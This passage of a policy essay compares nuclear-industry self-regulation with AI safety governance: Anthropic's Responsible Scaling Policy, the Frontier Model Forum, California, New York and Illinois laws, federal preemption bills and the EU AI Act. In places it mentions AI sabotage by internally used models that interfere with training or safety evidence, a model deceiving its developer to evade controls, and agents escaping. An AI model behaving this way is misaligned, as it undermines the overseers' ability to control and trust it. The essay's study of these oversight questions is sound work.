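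Coverage has been excellent in the United States because nobody may operate a power reactor without a federal licence, but it may soon weaken. Camacho reports that nine companies are taking part in a government programme to bring new reactor designs into operation quickly, and only one of them had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another hoped to join, and three said they might. An adviser to one of these three said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would supervise small reactors.

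Operators can learn from failures because minor ones are common and similar plants tend to fail in similar ways. INPO and WANO collect failure reports from around the world, but Peach Bottom's control-rod mistake shows that a lesson can reach a company without reaching the staff who run its reactors.

In the United States, the higher layers build on the lower ones and can act when those fail. For example, the NRC relies on INPO to oversee training programmes, but could still close the Peach Bottom plant. At the international level, the higher layers also build on the lower ones, but they cannot act when those fail.

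### What the layers depended on

Peach Bottom and Fukushima had layers of oversight before they failed, so INPO's better results elsewhere must be partly due to other conditions. Reactors are much alike, so a good procedure at one plant usually works at another. The utilities also had few secrets to protect, and in INPO's early decades most of them sold electricity in separate regions, so they could share training methods without losing customers to each other. AI developers compete for the same customers, and their training methods are among their most valuable secrets.

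Because INPO's ratings were confidential, a company could admit a fault without alarming the public or its investors. Confidentiality also let Philadelphia Electric's executives ignore INPO for two years. A similar body for AI could keep most findings private but automatically report repeated failures to the company's directors and the regulator.

Judging from the two cases, a regulator that can close plants matters more. Trout, drawing on Rees's work, adds that a constant threat of tougher regulation helps sustain self-regulation. That threat may be fading. Camacho reports that the NRC plans fewer inspections, and that its chairman justifies such plans by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. The AI Now Institute argues in *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* that White House orders in 2025 reduced the agency's independence and pressed it to license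 reactors faster. The institute campaigns on the issue, but the danger is plausible. If the NRC cuts inspections because INPO is effective, and INPO is effective partly because companies fear the NRC, both layers could weaken together.

Sharing losses seems to help, but insurance alone did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. The plant already had liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a group of commercial insurers. Trout sees this as a sign that a mutual insurer handles collective problems better, because the companies that own it pay for one another's mistakes. The Peach Bottom case suggests that even a mutual insurer may not be enough.

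### An INPO for AI

Trout proposes a similar arrangement for AI. The law would require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single mutual insurer they would own together. The insurer would inspect its members, set safety conditions and pay for safety research whose benefits no single company could keep to itself. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea. He concedes that the arrangement would not arise without government intervention, and he considers the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing safety body, very far from being an INPO.

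The proposal is meant to curb free-riding on the industry's reputation and to catch honest mistakes by developers who decide alone that a system is safe to release. Insurance helps less with the worst cases, since a payment after a global catastrophe might come too late for anyone, so its value would lie in the inspections.

Others have compared AI with nuclear power more broadly. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warned that one large AI disaster could make the public lose trust in the whole industry. In October 2026 Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, called the largest AI companies hostages of one another and urged them to learn from the nuclear industry's self-regulation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers are fairly optimistic about borrowing from nuclear safety. Some want developers to prove in advance that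 certain risks are below a set limit and to decide in advance which incidents they must report.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes discussions among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Lawfare argues for the same model because it has legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, which the Frontier Model Forum lacks. INPO relied on the NRC and NEIL for most of these.

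On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord. "They're going to be policing each other," Trump said (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord is less like INPO than that remark suggests, because each company is to strengthen its own internal controls, work with an independent auditor and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text allows that these steps might later become law.

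In reply, the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Tom Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, also argued against relying on the industry alone. The Peach Bottom case supports both arguments. The accord's board committees would give auditors the access to directors that INPO eventually used at Philadelphia Electric, but by then the government had already closed the plant.

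## AI developers: Anthropic's safety policy and the Frontier Model Forum

The accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 leaves most safety decisions to the companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published detailed rules for these decisions in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company first issued the policy in September 2023, rewrote it in February 2026, and then revised it four times in less than five months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

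### Who assesses, who decides and who can object

Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report. The report covers all publicly available models, as well as internal models that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks, either from automated research or from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Colleagues comment on the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release.

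The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Both bodies must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger. This extra check makes sense because every developer could make that argument while the total risk stayed high.

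Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about that officer can go to a director. Anthropic promises to protect employees who report from retaliation and not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report and can compare it with the public version.

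The Peach Bottom case shows why such channels are valuable, because the people who exposed the sleeping operators worked beside them. But those engineers could go to a regulator that could close the plant. Anthropic's policy lets a safety team warn the company's leaders but gives it no power to stop a release. The teams supply expertise to a hierarchy, so they are closer to a ministry's regional offices than to the farmers' societies of the zanjeras by the test applied to Australia's regional bodies. The firm is the lowest level that writes its own rules and can refuse instructions from outside.

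OpenAI's structure is similar. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decisions. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

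One lapse at Anthropic gives some idea of how well internal checks work. Since May 2025, the company has released models with automatic filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover the contractor chats until April 2026. In February 2026, during the lapse, Anthropic listed the safeguards among its policy's successes. The company disclosed the lapse in its August Risk Report, so its reporting system did reveal the failure, but only after the gap had lasted eleven months.

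### What outside reviewers see

The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge whether they agree with its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable once it has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The trust can request a review in other cases, but the AI commentator Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

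A reviewer receives a nearly complete report and has 30 days to comment publicly. The reviewing organization must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice. However, the review begins after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. The review can embarrass them, but they do not have to delay a release because of it.

Anthropic has also invited reviews that its policy did not require, mostly from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR was therefore willing to disagree publicly with a company it depended on for information.

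The terms of access have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers another section of the August report and is based solely on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" to close the gap between what the company knows about its systems and what evaluators know.

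Giving METR more access did not enable the public to check its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where redactions mattered, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

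That reason is hard to dismiss, because a detail that helps the public judge whether a system is safe may also help a less careful company build one sooner. American nuclear utilities rarely faced this problem because they had few secrets to protect from one another. If a regulator could inspect an AI company's evidence in confidence, it would not have to choose between publishing the evidence and taking the company's word.

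### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Earlier versions of the policy consisted largely of promises that, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, Anthropic would not train or release it without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this approach with a list of what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

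The two lists differ most on AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and regular tests of its models' alignment. Under the more demanding industry list, every developer should be able to argue convincingly that attackers backed by leading states could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, even by stealing them. The same should hold for malicious insiders, including the chief executive.

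In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the capability levels had turned out to be far more ambiguous than expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived before such studies finished. Anthropic's uncertainty about whether its own models are dangerous weakens its case for asking others to act.

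Politics was another reason. Anthropic had hoped that governments would recognize the dangers as models improved, but policy had shifted towards competition and economic growth. One company alone might also be unable to put in place some of the safeguards needed for stronger models. The research organization RAND had concluded that meeting its highest standard for protecting models was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

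These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Suppose one of the five invented developers, each with a 10% chance of a serious failure, stops work. The chance that at least one fails then drops from 41% to 34%. The pause increases the overall risk only if it raises the risk at each of the other four to more than about 12.3%. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether one company's pause would make its competitors nearly a quarter more dangerous. Evidence is scarce, since Anthropic wrote that the situation had not yet arisen.

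Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy at Anthropic, defended it in a personal post in February 2026. He wrote that Anthropic had always been free to revise its commitments, but that the old policy gave the impression that the company had bound itself to them. He took significant responsibility for the change and thought that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

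Critics saw the change as a retreat. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually with no single moment to set off an alarm. The objection is strong because a fixed threshold is most useful when a company has a commercial reason not to notice that it is crossing it. But a threshold is less useful if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it, as Anthropic found with biology.

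Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions the company's broader strategy, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "Race to the Top". Under this strategy, Anthropic builds leading models, shows that responsible practices are possible and uses competition for staff and customers to make other developers adopt them. Mowshowitz replies that this also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI, which is not worth it if Anthropic's own standards are inadequate, as he believes they are. The strategy has had some effect. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. It is harder to establish whether the policies made their models much safer.

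### The promises about competitors

Anthropic kept some commitments to delay its work, but made them depend on what other developers do. These commitments appear in Appendix A of its safety policy.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
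| It has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises apply when Anthropic is clearly ahead of other developers or when every developer is careful. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it makes no firm commitment to delay when several developers are close together and at least one is careless. For a weakest-link risk, restraint is most needed in that situation, although a single company's restraint also achieves the least there.

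West Basin's water contract also bound its signatories only if others accepted it. But the contract required acceptance by holders of 80% of the water rights, and a court confirmed that enough users had signed. Anthropic's competitors have signed nothing equivalent, and Anthropic alone judges whether its conditions hold. The second condition also requires strong evidence about every competitor. If there were four competitors, all careful, and Anthropic had an independent 70% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each, it would have strong evidence about all four only 24% of the time. Ostrom's "I will if you will" works where people can see what their neighbours do, but AI developers mostly can't see what their competitors do.

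### What changed after February

Some of the later revisions strengthened outside checks. Version 3.2, in April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report. Anthropic (2026) also clarifies in its log of policy updates, which covers revisions up to May, that it may pause development whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy does not require it to.

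Other changes gave the company more discretion. Version 3.0 required separate internal reviewers to comment on each Risk Report, while version 3.4 requires only that Anthropic seek comprehensive internal feedback. Complete reports now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic's stated reasons, the sensitivity of some information and its own growth, are plausible, but the change means fewer people can spot a misleading omission.

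The largest changes concerned the threshold for automated AI research. In February, Anthropic would have considered it met by a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The July version can be met in either of two ways:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects AI progress to run at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for much of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely.

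The policy uses an example to explain what doubled progress means. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined increase is ninefold. Two such years give an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so progress has doubled when developers achieve that in one year.

Under the July wording, steady or slowing progress does not meet the second test, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue without speeding up. The distinction is reasonable if the aim is to detect a self-reinforcing acceleration. But with this change, the company narrowed one of its own tests four months before announcing that it had crossed the threshold.

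Even under the narrower test, it was unclear whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In its August Risk Report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would give about a 76-fold increase instead of an 81-fold one. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

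On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a document for prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. Eight days earlier, the company had added to the same document that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. A safety threshold has limited use if a company recognizes only in retrospect that it has met it, so it makes sense for the policy to count expectations as well as results. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic redacted some of its forecasts.

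The determination also exposed a gap between the company's rules for its research and its rules for individual models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold. The duty to seek an outside review applies to reports on models that cross the threshold, so it is unclear whether the announcement triggered that duty. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

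### A problem for a higher level?

McKean's version of subsidiarity moves a task up until it reaches a level that represents everyone it affects. In version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic reasons similarly and comes unusually close to declaring that its own problem belongs at a higher level. The company wrote that the best way to carry out its recommendations was probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and judge their arguments for safety. It added that countries should then harmonize their rules.

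A company can be right about that and still find it convenient. One test is whether it helps build the higher level and would accept its authority. Amodei has publicly supported both. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside companies, limit how fast AI could improve itself and pace the most advanced development. Amodei opposed weakening companies' legal liability in exchange.

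Anthropic also acted alone. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. This suggests that Anthropic was still willing, after the February revision, to accept disadvantages that its competitors do not share. The pause doesn't restore the old promise, however, because Anthropic can choose to resume releases. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

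The February revision therefore described the problem accurately but also dropped a commitment. Marshall advised governments to help lower units before taking tasks away from them. Conversely, a lower unit that gives up a task before a higher one is ready may leave nobody responsible for it. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against biological weapons but gave up its promise to meet its strictest safety standards regardless of its competitors, and no other body has the authority to make all of them meet those standards.

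### What the Frontier Model Forum does

The Frontier Model Forum is the only layer of governance that the leading developers have built together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It still had those six members in mid-2026.

In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people who might misuse them, and capabilities that could endanger public safety. A company that finds a new way around its safeguards can use the agreement to warn the others before an attacker tries it on them. Outsiders can't easily judge how often this happens, because the exchanges are confidential.

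One use of the Forum became public in April 2026, when developers cooperated through it against Chinese firms that were copying their models. A firm can copy a model by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The copy may lack the original's safeguards. Each developer sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service, so by sharing evidence developers can find patterns that none would detect alone.

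Cooperation was relatively easy in this case because copying hurts every member commercially and reporting it does not require anyone to admit a mistake. INPO asks more of its members, because it inspects their plants. The Forum cannot inspect or punish its members, and it cannot bind companies that never joined, such as Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers. It also lacks the backing that INPO gets from an insurer and a regulator.

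*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) identifies another weakness in developers' policies, which concentrate on preventing failures and largely neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. The paper attributes this to incentives, since the company that prepares pays for it while everyone benefits. Its proposed remedies include advance commitments, shared procedures and permanent bodies for coordinating a response, and they draw on nuclear safety, pandemic planning and the protection of critical infrastructure.

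These preparations could matter a great deal, because containing half of all failures nearly halved the risk in the example of five developers. The Forum's information-sharing agreement could help by spreading a warning quickly, but a warning would not oblige any member to shut down a system.

### Models that stay inside the company

Anyone who buys access to a public model can test it, but outsiders can't test a model that a company keeps to itself. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web. Such a model can still be dangerous. Anthropic wrote in its policy that the risk of sabotage by AI is, for now, likely to apply most to systems used heavily inside major AI companies, because these systems could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety.

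The policy partly addresses this danger. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. But Anthropic itself decides whether a model meets that test, so the 30 days do not start until the company recognizes the danger.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also describes a pilot in which METR, an outside evaluator, assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot was closer to INPO's visits than anything the Forum's agreement provides, because one reviewer examined several competitors. However, the companies chose to take part, and the assessment covered only one month.

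Anthropic's pause on general release makes such access more important. The pause keeps new models from customers but does not by itself stop the company from using them to write code, run experiments or help build their successors. Rules that apply only when a developer releases a model would not cover any of that work.

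## Regulators in California, Washington and Brussels

Anthropic could rewrite its safety policy in February 2026 because no outside body had to agree. Some governments now require developers to have such policies and follow them. California did so first, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The European Union has more detailed rules and a stronger regulator. The White House and some members of Congress have spent a year trying to override the states.

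### California gives company policies legal force

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a general-purpose model, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

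A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it handles ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, outside evaluators and the risks of models it uses only internally. State officials do not approve the framework, and the law sets no limit on acceptable risk. But if a developer breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The same penalty applies to misleading statements about catastrophic risk and to failures to report incidents.

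This approach uses the companies' technical knowledge, which few legislators have. It also lets companies lower their standards without anyone's permission, though a developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise less, because precise promises are easier to break than vague ones.

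SB 53 also covers models that outsiders cannot test. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developers choose.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident excludes many near misses. The theft of a model or a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, unless it also meets another part of the definition. One other part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

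Employees who work on these risks may report serious concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the developer is not allowed to punish them for it. SB 53 does not give any official the power to stop a model's training or release, whereas the regulator that acted on such reports at Peach Bottom could order the plant to shut down.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The final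 law also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026).

New York went further than California in some respects. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's financial regulator received broad authority to write and enforce detailed rules. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Some of the Illinois law's duties, including the audits, start a year after the rest (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

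| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, some duties (including audits) from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

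California's law also overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It yields to federal law where preempted, and the state may let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict. New York can make a similar substitution, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Both states made these provisions before any federal layer existed, and there is still none.

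### A year of attempts to override the states

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to limit state AI regulation without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces these attempts from an executive order of 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.

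In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is invalid where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has authority to preempt state laws.

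Pressure can work without a legal victory. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's law, and in May, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker one based mainly on notices. The suits may not have been the only reason, but a state, like Australia's regional bodies, has to consider the consequences of refusing to give way.

Congress considered replacing state AI safety rules with federal ones. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) predicted that the draft would most affect the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan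 AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override those laws, but this is hard to reconcile with the draft's ban on "continuing in effect" any such law.

In July, the two representatives replaced the draft with the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the three states' laws as targets. In exchange, a federal official would set minimum requirements for company frameworks, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

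The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state regulator has under these laws. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. If the developer challenged the order, the secretary would have to justify it.

The November elections changed the bargaining. Trahan (2026) reports in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that Democrats won majorities in both chambers. On 19 November she proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Her planned update would also place independent evaluators inside the largest developers, require reports of near misses and let the government order specific corrections.

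The FRONTIER Act is not law, so the state laws remain in force for now. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee, and the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

### One rulebook or several?

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's supporters want uniform rules to replace what they call a patchwork. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws on frontier safety as substantially harmonized and, in effect, a national standard. A developer can satisfy all three on the main points by following the strictest rule, for example by reporting within 72 hours and hiring an auditor. Its costs would rise sharply only if states began to make conflicting demands.

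Representation is a better argument for national rules. If the strictest state sets the standard for everyone, legislators in Illinois are in effect governing people in Texas who cannot vote for them. McKean's version of subsidiarity would move that decision to the national level. The federal government also has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that states lack.

The states' defenders can reply that Washington has offered no working substitute. An executive order that defeats a state law without replacing it would leave a gap in governance, as Nepal's irrigation department did at Chiregad. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar point when he signed SB 53, presenting it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework.

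States can also try different rules. Illinois added audits after New York dropped them, and other states will be able to see whether the audits help. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Under a ceiling, no state could correct a federal mistake. A floor avoids this problem, but someone has to decide which law is more protective. If a federal law required audits but allowed 15 days to report an incident, New York's law would be stricter on reporting and weaker on audits. New York's deadline would survive if the laws were compared point by point, but might not if they were compared as a whole.

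Opponents of regulation warn that it would cause America to lose its lead to China. Trahan considers this debunked because many leading AI companies have stayed in California. Those companies have spent less than a year under a light law, which is some evidence that transparency rules are manageable but little evidence about the effect of a power to halt development.

### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

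OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published two days before news of the June draft, proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the rules that states have developed and then preempt them. Large developers would publish frameworks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and undergo yearly audits. States would keep their authority over other subjects, such as protecting children.

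The most capable models would also need an evaluation by a federal testing office, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, before public release. The office could recommend safeguards but not block a release. If it missed its deadline, even because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI would also have the office certify private assessors to periodically examine powerful internal models and the companies' progress towards AI that improves itself.

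OpenAI proposes more testing than any of the three states requires, and its concern about slow evaluations is reasonable. But the company would be subject to these rules and has an interest in how they work. Under the deadline clause, Congress could weaken the system by underfunding the office. OpenAI also says that democratic governments, rather than companies, must determine the safeguards, yet its proposal lets the developer decide whether to release a model.

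### From a company's framework to Brussels

In the European Union, each developer's own framework sits under a Code of Practice, which in turn sits under the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office supervises this arrangement. The Act, a 2024 law that applies directly in every member state, states the main duties broadly. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes such risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

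The Code of Practice turns these duties into steps. Independent experts drafted it with comments from developers, researchers and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A developer that signs its safety chapter must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, write a framework, and give it to the AI Office. Before releasing a model, the developer must explain to the office why the remaining risk is acceptable. Deadlines for first reports of serious incidents range from two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

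Developers of general-purpose AI models that fall under the EU's AI Act must comply with it whether or not they sign the voluntary code of practice. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other developers have to show it another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

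The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model directly, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

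California and the EU both start from documents that the companies write. California mainly checks whether a developer kept its promises, while the EU's AI Office can also judge whether the promises were good enough, which requires expert staff. The office can withdraw a model only from the European market, and it has no power to close a laboratory in San Francisco.

### The disputed exemption for research

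The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. The exemption protects experiments that may never become products, but it also covers the period when a developer knows least about a new model. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think it exempts the testing of AI agents from the law.

There are arguments for reading the exemption more narrowly. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test in which agents reach other people's computers might count as such testing. But the Act defines that testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape does not fit the definition. The code requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act. The Commission's planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI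 may force it to take a position.

The answer matters most for models that a company never sells. If the exemption covers them, the Commission may have no power over a company's most capable model while it is being used to build the next one. SB 53 at least requires summaries of the risk from internal use, and the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt such use in an emergency.

### Auditors with a government licence

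Governments struggle to hire people who can assess frontier models, and developers have reasons to assess their own models too favourably. In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" to address both problems. The government would set a level of safety and license private regulators to achieve it, and every developer would have to hire one. The private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would check their results and revoke the licences of those that failed.

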